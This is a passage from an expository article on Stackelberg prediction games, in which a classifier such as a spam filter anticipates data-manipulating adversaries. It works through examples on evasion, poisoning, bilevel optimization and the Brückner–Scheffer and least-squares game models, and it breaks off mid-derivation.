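# Stackelberg prediction games between learners and data-manipulating adversaries

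## Prediction when the data react to the predictor

A Stackelberg prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between a learner and an adversary. The learner builds a predictive model from past examples and puts it to use. The adversary sees the model and then changes the data it will have to classify, so the learner has to anticipate this reaction when choosing a model. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output first and the others adjust to it.

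Spam filtering is the usual example. A mail provider fits a filter to old messages so that it can separate spam from legitimate mail. Most learning methods assume that old and new mail follow the same distribution, which means roughly that a word such as "free" will appear in next year's spam about as often as in last year's. Spam senders break this assumption by designing their campaign templates to get past the filter, as *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) describes. Credit card fraud works in much the same way. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) mentions thieves who adjust the amounts they charge, and the kinds of business they charge at, to avoid setting off the card company's alarms.

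Spam changes in response to the filter, so a provider that installs a different filter will get differently disguised spam. Treating this as ordinary drift and retraining the filter every so often ignores that dependence. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explain in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for drifting data let the source of the data change over time, but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

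The adversary in a prediction game is usually a much better optimizer than the attackers in one study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had manipulated with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

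### Changing new data versus changing the training data

An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the learner is still gathering examples. Security researchers call this poisoning, and they call the manipulation of new inputs to a finished model evasion. NIST dates the first poisoning attack on spam classification to 2008. Loiseau (2016), in the lecture course *Network Economics*, gives figures for attacks on SpamBayes, a simple filter that judges messages by their content. In one attack, the attacker sends spam containing every word in the vocabulary. After training on these messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that the user switches it off. The attacker needs to control only 1% of the training set to do this. In another attack, the attacker gets spam into the training set under the wrong label. With control of 10% of the set,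 the attacker can get 90% of spam into the inbox.

Stackelberg prediction games model evasion, in which the learner trains on past data that the adversary has not manipulated, and the adversary changes only later data. Dalvi and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It simplifies what happens in practice, since an email provider that retrains on last month's mail is training on messages that spammers had already adapted to last month's filter.

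### A filter game with numbers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a cost for each player under every combination of actions. Suppose a spammer has ten messages to send. The learner can install a lenient or strict filter, and the spammer can send the messages unchanged or rewrite them first.

The lenient filter lets through 2 spam messages if the spammer leaves them plain and 6 if the spammer rewrites them. The strict filter lets through 1 plain message or 3 rewritten ones, but it also blocks some legitimate mail, which adds 4 to the learner's loss. Each spam message that gets through adds 1 to the learner's loss, and each one the filter blocks adds 1 to the spammer's. Rewriting adds a further 3 to the spammer's loss. The total losses are as follows, with the learner's first in each pair.

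| | Spammer sends plain | Spammer rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter | 2, 8 | 6, 7 |
| Strict filter | 5, 9 | 7, 10 |

A best response is the action that minimizes a player's cost, given what the other player does. Against the lenient filter, the spammer's best response is to rewrite (a cost of 7 instead of 8). Against the strict filter, rewriting gets only two more messages through and adds 3 to the spammer's cost, so the best response is to send plain (9 instead of 10). The learner's best response is the lenient filter in both columns.

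If the two instead choose at the same time, the learner installs the lenient filter, since its loss is lower with that filter whatever the spammer does. The spammer anticipates this and rewrites. The learner's loss is then 6 and the spammer's is 7. This pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can reduce its loss by changing its own action alone.

Suppose instead that the learner moves first and the spammer sees the filter before acting. If the learner installs the lenient filter, the spammer rewrites and the learner's loss is 6, as before. If the learner installs the strict filter, the spammer sends the plain message and the loss is 5. The learner should therefore install the strict filter. This choice and the spammer's response form the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best choice expecting the follower to best-respond. Although the strict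 filter has the higher loss in both columns, committing to it first lowers the learner's loss by 1 because the spammer no longer finds rewriting worthwhile.

The learner must be bound to its choice of filter, because a promise alone would not change the spammer's behavior. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a similar two-by-two game, in which committing first raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2 but merely announcing the move achieves nothing. Here, a learner who only promised the strict filter would want to switch to the lenient one once the spammer had sent plain messages, since switching would reduce the learner's loss from 5 to 2. The spammer would foresee the switch and rewrite the messages anyway.

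Conitzer also shows that a leader may do better still by committing to choose its action at random with fixed probabilities. In the filter game, a learner who uses the strict filter on a random 51% of messages and the lenient one on the rest still makes rewriting slightly unprofitable, and its average loss is only about 3.53. This requires that the spammer know the probabilities but not which filter will be applied to a given message. The prediction games in the spam literature mostly have the learner pick a single model instead.

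A game is zero-sum when one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Conitzer explains that in such games, if both players may randomize, a leader's optimal strategies are the same as its Nash equilibrium strategies, and they minimize the worst loss the opponent can inflict. The filter game is not zero-sum, because the spammer does not care about lost legitimate mail and the learner does not bear the effort of rewriting spam. Moving first helps in this game because the players' losses differ in these ways.

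With a real filter the learner chooses from a continuum of models, and the table becomes an optimization problem. Write $w$ for the parameters of the model, $D$ for the data after the adversary has changed them, and $L$ and $A$ for the costs of learner and adversary. The learner solves

$$\min_{w} \; L(w, D^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D^* \in \arg\min_{D} \; A(w, D).$$

The constraint requires $D^*$ to be a best response to $w$. An optimization problem whose constraints include the solution of a second optimization problem is called a bilevel problem. If the adversary has several best responses, the formula also needs a rule for which one the learner should expect. Bilevel problems are hard in general. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) cites Jeroslow's proof that even the version with purely linear costs and constraints is NP-hard, which means that no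 known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The linear version remains NP-hard when the follower's aim is the exact opposite of the leader's.

### A classifier that anticipates the spammer

Dalvi and colleagues brought game theory to this problem in 2004, modelling a classifier and a spammer that both have costs. They started with naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. It scores each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold.

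The spammer knows all of these scores. For each message that the filter would block, the spammer finds the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the experiments, a delivered message was worth 20 and each added word cost 1, so the spammer would add at most about twenty words.

The improved classifier then reasons backwards. Faced with a message that looks innocent, it asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

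$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \,:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. If many likely spam messages lead to $x'$, the classifier blocks it, however harmless its words.

The test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when the mail was unaltered. The table shows how many were missed after a simulated spammer altered the spam, when blocking a legitimate message counts ten times as much as missing a spam message.

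| What the spammer may do | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the anticipating classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Add words, at a fixed price per word | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a price per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Naive Bayes missed every spam message under the first attack, while the classifier that anticipated the attack caught nearly all of the spam that naive Bayes had lost to it. The anticipating classifier blocked one legitimate message in the synonym setting and none in the other two, against two for naive Bayes. The paper's explanation is that the spammer hardly ever sends a message undisguised, so a message that looks like raw spam is probably legitimate and the classifier lets it pass. By the same reasoning, a spammer who did not disguise a message would get it through. The simulated spammer behaved exactly as the classifier assumed, so the figures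 measure the benefit of anticipation when the assumption about the opponent is right.

The spammer responded to plain naive Bayes, believing that nobody expected an attack, and the classifier moved last, so this was not yet a Stackelberg game led by the learner. When the two sides continued for further rounds in the word-adding setting, play never settled. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent words available, the retrained filter came to treat those words as signs of spam, and the spammer dropped them. One round later the words looked innocent again, and the spammer returned to them. The classifier's average result alternated between two values.

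Dalvi and colleagues also found a Nash equilibrium for a special case with all-or-nothing costs, but judged the general problem of finding one intractable because the number of possible classifiers grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. Their model gives each side full knowledge of the other's parameters. They conceded that this is unlikely in practice, and Lowd and Meek soon wrote in *Adversarial Learning* that it is unrealistic to assume attackers know the classifier perfectly.

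### Preparing for the worst

In much of the other work of that decade, the learner assumes a limit on how far the data can change and minimizes its loss under the most damaging change within that limit, without modelling the spammer's motives.

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, let an opponent delete up to $K$ features from each example, such as words from an email or pixels from an image. The opponent removes the $K$ features that contribute most to the correct answer. For example, if a filter scores the four telltale words in a spam message 3, 1, 1 and 1, the total falls from 6 to 3 when the spammer drops the first word. If the filter scores each word 1.5, dropping one lowers the total only from 6 to 4.5. Training against the worst deletion therefore pushes the learner to spread weight over many features. In a synthetic test with one highly informative feature, the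 error of a standard support vector machine rose as that feature was deleted more often, while the error of their classifier stayed roughly flat. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2010), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, extended the idea to adversaries that corrupt features as well as delete them.

Other models limit how much the data can change. Brückner and Scheffer describe one by El Ghaoui and colleagues in which each training example can lie anywhere inside a small box around its recorded position. They also describe the minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues, which uses only the mean and covariance of each class and minimizes the largest error rate compatible with them.

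All of these are essentially zero-sum games, and Brückner and Scheffer object to that. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while a mail provider wants to catch spam and block almost no legitimate mail. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, and a learner who treats them as such prepares for attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out. In the filter game above, a worst-case learner compares the largest loss in each row, 6 for the lenient filter and 7 for the strict one, and installs the lenient filter. But the loss of 7 arises only if the spammer spends 3 to rescue two messages. A learner who takes the spammer's costs into account installs the strict filter and has a loss of 5.

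The reduction in the learner's loss depends on estimating the spammer's costs correctly. If rewriting cost the spammer 1 instead of 3, the spammer would rewrite against the strict filter too, and a learner that expected plain messages would lose 7. The worst-case learner loses 6 either way. Globerson and Roweis chose the worst case to avoid assumptions about how the deletions come about, and failing camera pixels, one of their examples, have no profit motive to model. Spammers do have one, so the objection to assuming the worst case seems right for spam as long as somebody can estimate the spammer's costs reasonably well.

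When one player's loss is no longer the other's gain, the order of moves starts to matter. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) has both players move simultaneously and identifies conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Other researchers let the adversary move first, which leaves the learner the easy job of fitting a model to data whose changes it already knows. Brückner and Scheffer thought the order should be reversed, because spammers can test messages on a filter before they send a campaign, and in 2011 they gave the learner the first move.

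## The 2011 spam-filter game and how it is solved

In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game, the learner commits to a spam filter, and the people who send mail then see it and rewrite their messages. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, has in mind a filter that a security company ships to its customers' computers. Spammers can test as many messages on it as they like until the next release. The game covers a single round. Spam campaigns follow one another for years, but Brückner argues that spammers want each campaign to make a profit, so they would hardly accept losses in one round to gain an advantage later.

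The filter represents a message $x$ by a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called its feature vector. In the simplest case, the list has a 1 for every vocabulary word that occurs in the message and a 0 for every word that does not. The filter multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score $w^\top\phi(x)$. If the score is positive, the filter treats the message as spam.

### What each player pays

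Ideally both players would base their costs on future mail, but nobody has that yet. Brückner and Scheffer therefore take $n$ old messages with known labels and work out what these would look like if their senders had rewritten them in response to the filter. Write $x_i$ for an old message, $x_i'$ for its rewritten form, and $y_i$ for its label, which is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail. $D$ is the whole rewritten collection. The learner's cost is

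$$L(w, D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \ell_L\big(w^\top\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The loss $\ell_L$ is large when the score indicates the wrong class. The positive factors $c_i$ add up to 1 and let a provider count some messages more heavily, since losing a business letter does more harm than letting through an advertisement. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights, which keeps the filter from fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

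The adversary's cost has a similar form:

$$A(w, D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \ell_A\big(w^\top\phi(x_i'),\, y_i\big) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac12\lVert \phi(x_i')-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The second sum is the transformation cost, a penalty on the adversary for moving the data away from their original form. A larger $\gamma$ increases the penalty for every change. Because the distance is squared, moving a feature by 0.1 incurs a hundredth of the penalty for moving it by 1. The formula also penalizes changes to every word equally, so a spammer incurs the same penalty for dropping "the" as for dropping the name of the product. Brückner and Scheffer note that the real cost may depend on how badly the change distorts the content of the message, but their formula leaves this out.

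The adversary in this game stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not. Brückner argues that these senders can be merged into one player because they all want their messages delivered and do not compete with each other. In their experiments, Brückner and Scheffer set all the factors $c_i$ and $a_i$ to $1/n$, and the worked examples below use the same values.

### Choosing a filter against the best response

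Let $B(w)$ be the set of the adversary's best responses to the filter $w$, that is, all the rewritten collections that minimize $A(w, D)$. The learner's equilibrium choice is

$$w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \max_{D \in B(w)} L(w, D).$$

If the adversary has several best responses, the learner minimizes its loss under the one that hurts it most. A worst-case learner instead minimizes its maximum loss over everything the adversary could do, as in the two-by-two filter game above.

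To compute $w^*$, the learner has to know the adversary's cost function, including $\gamma$, and assume that the adversary minimizes it. The adversary has to know $w$ exactly.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Schmidt and Beck (2021), in *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, give a small example that helps explain why even linear bilevel problems are NP-hard. The leader picks a number $x$ between 0 and 1. The follower then picks the largest $y$ that exceeds neither $x$ nor $1-x$. If the leader's own constraints require $y = 0$, then $x$ must be 0 or 1. The follower's linear problem thus turns a continuous choice into a yes-or-no decision, and problems with many yes-or-no decisions are hard in general. Schmidt and Beck also cite a 1994 proof that even checking whether a candidate solution is the best in its neighbourhood is NP-hard.

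Suppose a spammer wants a low score and can either keep the word "free", which has weight $w$, or remove it at a penalty of 1.5 (with $\gamma = 3$). The spammer keeps the word while $w$ is below 1.5, so the spam score rises as the learner raises the weight. Above 1.5 the spammer removes the word and the score falls to 0. At exactly 1.5, both choices are best responses. The learner's objective jumps at that point, and a method that follows slopes can't detect the jump in advance.

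Brückner and Scheffer attribute the difficulty of solving the game to the constraint that a rewritten message must be a possible message. Recent work on linear problems also suggests that the follower's constraints matter a great deal. In *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions*, Ketkov and Prokopyev (2025) prove that linear bilevel problems can be solved in polynomial time when the number of follower constraints is fixed, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Brückner and Scheffer drop the adversary's constraints altogether.

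### One equation per message

Suppose that the adversary may turn $\phi(x_i)$ into any feature vector $u$ whatever. Suppose also that $\ell_A$ is smooth and convex in the score, so that its slope never falls as the score rises. The adversary can then treat each message separately and, leaving out the common factor $1/n$, minimizes

$$\ell_A(w^\top u,\, y_i) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert u - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

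The first term is convex and the second is strictly convex, so there is exactly one minimum, and it lies where the gradient is zero:

$$\ell_A'(w^\top u,\, y_i)\, w + \gamma\,\big(u - \phi(x_i)\big) = 0 .$$

Here $\ell_A'$ is the slope of the adversary's loss with respect to the score. Rearranging gives

$$u = \phi(x_i) + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ell_A'(w^\top u,\, y_i).$$

Every message therefore moves along the weight vector. The geometric reason is that a move at right angles to $w$ leaves the score unchanged and still costs money, so the adversary never makes one. All that remains to be found is how far the message moves. The new score is $w^\top\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, and putting this into the formula for $\tau_i$ leaves one equation in one unknown:

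$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top\phi(x_i) + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\; y_i\big).$$

As $\tau_i$ grows, the left side rises and the right side never does, so the equation has a single solution.

For example, suppose the filter uses two words, "free" with weight 2 and "meeting" with weight $-1$, so that $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 5$. A spam message contains "free" but not "meeting", so its feature vector is $(1, 0)$ and its score is 2. Let the adversary's loss be the score, which has slope 1, and let $\gamma = 10$. Then $\tau = -0.1$ and the message moves to $(0.8,\, 0.1)$, with a little less of "free" and a little of "meeting". Its score drops by 0.5 to 1.5, and the adversary's penalty for changing the message is 0.25.

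Theorem 1 of the 2011 paper puts these equations into the learner's problem in place of the adversary's optimization:

$$\min_{w,\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n}\; \sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\ell_L\big(w^\top\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \tau_i + \frac{n\,a_i}{\gamma}\,\ell_A'\big(w^\top\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\, y_i\big)=0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

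A solution of this problem gives a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. The maximum over best responses is no longer needed, because each message has only one best feature vector. Several differently worded messages may share that vector, but the filter gives them all the same score, so the adversary's choice among them does not affect the learner's loss.

The theorem also makes the problem much smaller. One of the paper's mail collections has 541,713 word features. With 400 training messages, describing the adversary's move in full would take more than 216 million numbers. The theorem reduces this to 400.

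### Feature vectors that belong to no email

The proof requires the feature map $\phi$ to be surjective, which means that every possible list of numbers is the feature vector of some message. Real mail does not satisfy this condition when the features record which words are present. Each feature is then either 0 or 1, so no message has the feature vector $(0.8,\, 0.1)$.

In the two-word example, a real spammer can only add or remove whole words, at a cost of $\gamma/2$ each. With $\gamma = 10$, a change costs 5 and lowers the score by at most 2, so the real spammer leaves the message alone and the score stays at 2, although the theorem predicts 1.5. With $\gamma = 3$, a change costs 1.5, so the real spammer removes "free" and the score falls to 0, while the theorem predicts 0.33. The simplified adversary can be more or less damaging than the real one. The approximation probably works better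 for long messages, where many small fractional changes can approximate a few whole ones, but the theorem gives no bound on the error.

In the experiments, Brückner and Scheffer passed the word lists through a form of principal component analysis, which describes each message by its position along the main directions in which the training messages vary. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, explain that this step serves to represent yes-or-no word features in a continuous space. It does not make the map surjective, however, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many word lists, which still occupy only finitely many points after the transformation. The 2011 paper presents the theorem as covering a special case of the bilevel problem. In his thesis, Brückner calls the problem it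 covers a relaxed version, which seems the better description for email.

Benfield and colleagues keep the original word features. Their adversary chooses the parameters of a probability distribution and draws messages from it, so its choice is continuous even though the words are discrete. They also allow the adversary to have several distinct best responses.

### What the solver finds

The problem in Theorem 1 is a single-level optimization problem, but it is not convex. The unknowns $\tau_i$ and $w$ multiply each other in the term $\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the objective can have several local minima.

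Brückner and Scheffer propose sequential quadratic programming. At each step, the solver approximates the problem near its current guess using a quadratic objective and linear constraints, then moves to the solution of that easier problem. They show that these methods can reach a point satisfying the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, provided that $\ell_L$ has two continuous derivatives and $\ell_A$ is convex and has three. At such a stationary point, no small permitted step lowers the original objective to first order. The point may be a global minimum, only a local one, or a saddle point.

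The difference can matter in very small cases. Take a single legitimate message with one feature equal to 1, and set $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The adversary's loss is again the score, so $\tau = -1$ and the score after rewriting is $w - w^2$. If the learner uses the logistic loss, its cost is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,w-w^2}\big) + 0.05\,w^2 .$$

The objective is lowest at $w \approx -1.38$, where it is 0.13. It has a second local minimum at $w \approx 2.21$, where it is 0.31. A solver that starts at $w = 1$ and only moves downhill ends up at the second one. The resulting filter gives honest mail a high score and depends on the sender working hard to bring the score down.

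Theorem 1 guarantees an equilibrium only for a true solution of the problem, so a filter trained this way may not be the equilibrium filter. The experiments used Ipopt, a general solver for nonlinear problems, and the paper does not show how close Ipopt's solutions came to the global optimum. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) still describes the bilevel problem as nonconvex and NP-hard in general, although global solutions can be found when both players have squared losses and the predictor is linear.

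The learner can also solve the game without writing out any feature vectors. A kernel is a function $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two messages are and equals $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ for some feature map. Brückner and Scheffer write the weight vector as a combination of the training messages, $w = \sum_j \alpha_j\phi(x_j)$. Scores and the length of $w$ then depend only on the kernel:

$$w^\top\phi(x_i)=\sum_j \alpha_j k(x_i,x_j), \qquad \lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_{j,k}\alpha_j\alpha_k k(x_j,x_k).$$

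The solver finds $n$ numbers $\alpha_j$ and $n$ numbers $\tau_i$, regardless of the number of features. It cannot recover the rewritten messages this way, but the learner only needs the filter. Writing $w$ in this form is routine for ordinary classifiers, because any part of $w$ outside the span of the training messages increases the penalty without changing those messages' scores. In this game such a part also increases $\lVert w\rVert^2$ and with it the adversary's shift, so the usual argument does not apply directly. Brückner and Scheffer report that with a linear kernel, the kernel version, the raw word features and the principal components all gave the same solution, and that the principal components were generally the fastest for training sets of reasonable size.

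### An adversary who wants the filter to fail

The choice of $\ell_A$ determines what the senders want. Brückner and Scheffer work out three versions.

In the first, the adversary's loss is the negative of the learner's, $\ell_A = -\ell_L$. This is nearly the worst-case setting of earlier work. Brückner points out that the game is strictly zero-sum only if $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both zero, since otherwise each player also has a penalty of its own that doesn't benefit the other.

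Theorem 1 does not apply here because it requires a convex $\ell_A$. Here $\ell_A = -\ell_L$, and $\ell_L$ and $-\ell_L can both be convex only if $\ell_L$ is a straight line. Brückner and Scheffer instead let the adversary move each message to the most harmful point within a limited region around its original position. The learner then minimizes the sum of these worst-case losses. If the region is a ball of radius $r$, the adversary can move a score by at most $r\lVert w\rVert$. For the two-word filter, a radius of 0.22 allows the same half-point drop as before.

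With the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - yz)$ for a score $z$, this becomes a method that Teo, Globerson and colleagues had already developed in *Convex Learning with Invariances*. The hinge loss is the standard loss for a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. Teo and colleagues train an SVM on the most damaging version of each example. In their spam test, the adversary could multiply the counts of up to $K$ words by factors within a fixed range, such as 0.5 to 1.5. With a range of 0 to 1, the method includes the word deletions of Globerson and Roweis.

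The worst-case version is easier to solve because it is convex. For any fixed change to the data, the quantity inside the maximum is linear in the weights, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. A solver can therefore find the global minimum if it can find the worst change for each message. Teo and colleagues find this change efficiently for word counts, without needing a surjective feature map.

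The drawback is that this version assumes honest senders rewrite their mail to look more like spam, because its adversary stands for all senders and wants the learner to be wrong. The learner guards against this by becoming more lenient toward borderline mail, which helps the spammers. Teo and colleagues can avoid the problem by letting the permitted changes depend on the message's class.

### An adversary who wants low scores

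In the second version the adversary's loss is simply the score, $\ell_A(z) = z$. All senders want low scores, and they want them equally badly whether or not the message would have gone through anyway. The slope is always 1, so $\tau_i = -1/\gamma$ for every message and every score falls by the same amount,

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

For the two-word filter with $\gamma = 10$, the drop is $5/10 = 0.5$. An ordinary SVM is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most $-1$. A learner who expects every score to fall by 0.5 aims for at least 1.5 on the original spam and at most $-0.5$ on the original legitimate mail. After the senders rewrite all the mail, these thresholds become 1 and $-1$ again. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes changes more heavily, so the correction shrinks. With the same weights and $\gamma = 50$, the drop is only 0.1, and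 as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the game becomes the ordinary SVM.

This is the SVM with uneven margins that Li and Shawe-Taylor introduced in *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation* to recognize document categories with very few training examples. Those examples may sit close together and represent the category badly, so it makes sense to leave more room on their side of the boundary. On the 30 smallest categories of a Reuters news collection, an ordinary SVM had an average F1 score of 0, and the version with uneven margins reached 0.484. (F1 combines the share of relevant documents found with the share of flagged documents that are relevant.) The same remedy works for spam filtering, where past spam represents future spam badly for a different reason.

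Li and Shawe-Taylor also prove that using uneven margins is equivalent to shifting the threshold of an ordinary SVM, apart from changes to the scale and the error penalty. If every score is going to fall by half a point, the learner can keep the same weights and lower the threshold by half a point. This makes the adversary with linear loss a rather weak test of the game-theoretic approach, at least when the filter has an adjustable threshold. Brückner and Scheffer's filter has none, so it has to compensate for the shift through its weights.

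The size of the drop depends on the weights, and this is the only thing a fixed shift misses. If the learner doubles all the weights in the two-word filter, the original spam score doubles from 2 to 4, but the drop quadruples from 0.5 to 2. The rewritten message then scores 2, compared with 1.5 before. Tripling the weights gives an original score of 6 and a drop of 4.5, so the rewritten message scores 1.5 again. Larger weights give senders more reason to change their messages, so beyond a certain point, increasing the weights lowers the rewritten message's score.

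### An adversary who wants delivery

A sender whose message already has a very low score gains little by lowering it further. The third version takes account of this with the logistic loss, $\ell_A(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, which is close to zero for low scores and rises almost in a straight line for high ones. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the equation for each message becomes

$$\tau_i = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top\phi(x_i)+\tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2)}} .$$

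The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it quickly because both sides are smooth. The table compares the two kinds of sender for $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 5$ and $\gamma = 10$.

| Original score | Drop with linear loss | Drop with logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| −4 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Senders make nearly the full change to messages that the filter would block and almost none to messages that are safely through. The learner can no longer respond by moving the threshold alone, because the drop differs from message to message. This version meets all the conditions on the adversary's loss in Theorem 1, and it did better overall than the other two in Brückner and Scheffer's comparison on dated mail.

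### How much the modelled senders rewrite

Brückner and Scheffer also examined how the adversary with logistic loss changes each kind of mail. They fixed the learner's penalty $\lambda$, varied $\gamma$, and measured the average number of words the senders added and deleted per message.

| Weight of transformation cost, γ | Added to spam | Deleted from spam | Added to legitimate mail | Deleted from legitimate mail |
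|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At the lowest penalty for changing a message, the senders change about 32 words in a spam message and 3 in a legitimate one. From $\gamma = 64$ upward they leave legitimate mail almost unchanged, even though the formula penalizes honest senders and spammers equally and gives them the same aim. Brückner and Scheffer explain that the learner and an honest sender both want the message to get through, so the sender has little reason to change it. They take this result as a sign that the model is realistic, because few honest senders, except perhaps newsletter publishers, write with spam filters in mind.

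The result depends heavily on the choice of loss. With the linear loss, the same model would move legitimate mail exactly as far as spam. Nobody compared the counts with real spammers' edits, so the table shows only how the model behaves.

The formula in Brückner's thesis adds up all the increases in a message's word features and, separately, all the decreases, so the counts do not refer to whole words either. An average of 14.6 additions could mean about fifteen new words, or 146 words whose features each rose by 0.1.

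Brückner and Scheffer describe the number of changes as inversely proportional to $\gamma$, but it falls much more slowly. Between the first row and the last, the penalty on changes grows by a factor of 256, while additions to spam fall only by a factor of about 18. This is probably partly because a spammer who faces a small penalty soon lowers the score to a point where further changes bring little benefit. The learner also chooses a new filter for each $\gamma$, and it has good reason to avoid large weights when the penalty is small.

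## Least-squares games that can be solved exactly

Brückner and Scheffer's solver can stop at a filter that is only locally optimal. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh, 2020) describes a narrower game in which the learner can always find the global optimum. The predictor is linear and both players have squared losses. Later papers call this game SPG-LS, for Stackelberg prediction game with least-squares loss.

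In one of their examples, a health insurer predicts a customer's medical costs from age, body mass index, smoking and a few other features, and the customer may misreport some of them to get a lower quote. Each training example has three parts: the true features $x$, the true label $y$ (here the actual costs), and the label $z$ that the adversary wants the learner to predict. The insurer gets these examples by carefully checking a small sample of customers, because checking everyone would be too expensive. It then commits to a weight vector $w$ and predicts $w^\top x$ for whatever features it receives.

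The adversary sees $w$ and replaces $x$ with the $\hat x$ that minimizes

$$(w^\top \hat x - z)^2 + \gamma\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 .$$

The learner minimizes the sum of $(w^\top \hat x_i - y_i)^2$ over its training examples, each manipulated in this way. Its objective has no penalty for large weights, unlike the learner's objective in the 2011 game.

### The prediction as a weighted average

Setting the adversary's gradient to zero gives

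$$(w^\top\hat x - z)\,w + \gamma(\hat x - x) = 0 .$$

As before, the adversary moves the data along $w$, but the equation for the length of the move is now linear, because the slope of a squared loss is a straight line. Write $p$ for the manipulated prediction $w^\top\hat x$ and let $\alpha = w^\top w/\gamma$. Multiplying the equation by $w$ gives $p = w^\top x + \alpha(z-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{\alpha z + w^\top x}{1+\alpha}.$$

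The prediction is a weighted average of what the model would predict from honest data and what the adversary wants. Suppose the honest prediction is 5,000 dollars and the customer wants 4,700. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the insurer predicts 4,900, and with $\alpha = 2$ it predicts 4,800. As in the 2011 game, larger weights lead to more manipulation and a larger $\gamma$ leads to less.

Let $m$ be the number of training examples and $n$ the number of features. Stack the examples into a matrix $X$ with $m$ rows, and the labels into vectors $y$ and $z$. The bilevel problem becomes

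$$\min_w\;\left\lVert \frac{\alpha z + Xw}{1+\alpha} - y\right\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{w^\top w}{\gamma}.$$

The adversary's optimization has disappeared, but the problem is still not convex, because $w$ appears in the denominator as well.

The smallest interesting case has one example with one feature: $x = 1$, $y = 1$, $z = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$. The prediction is $w/(1+w^2)$, which never exceeds 1/2 and reaches 1/2 at $w = 1$. The best weight is therefore 1, and the loss is $(1/2-1)^2 = 1/4$. The adversary responds by halving the feature. Raising the weight to 2 would lower the prediction to 0.4, because the adversary would then cut the feature to 0.2. (If both players moved at the same time, this example would have no equilibrium in fixed choices of $w$ and $\hat x$.)

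An ordinary least-squares fit to the honest data also gives $w = 1$, so the learner gains nothing here by anticipating the manipulation, but only because $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 4$, the best weight is 2 and the manipulated prediction is exactly 1, while the ordinary fit would still use $w = 1$ and predict 0.8.

### Searching for the lowest loss

Bishop and colleagues solve the problem by guessing the lowest achievable loss and correcting the guess. For a guess $q$, they compute

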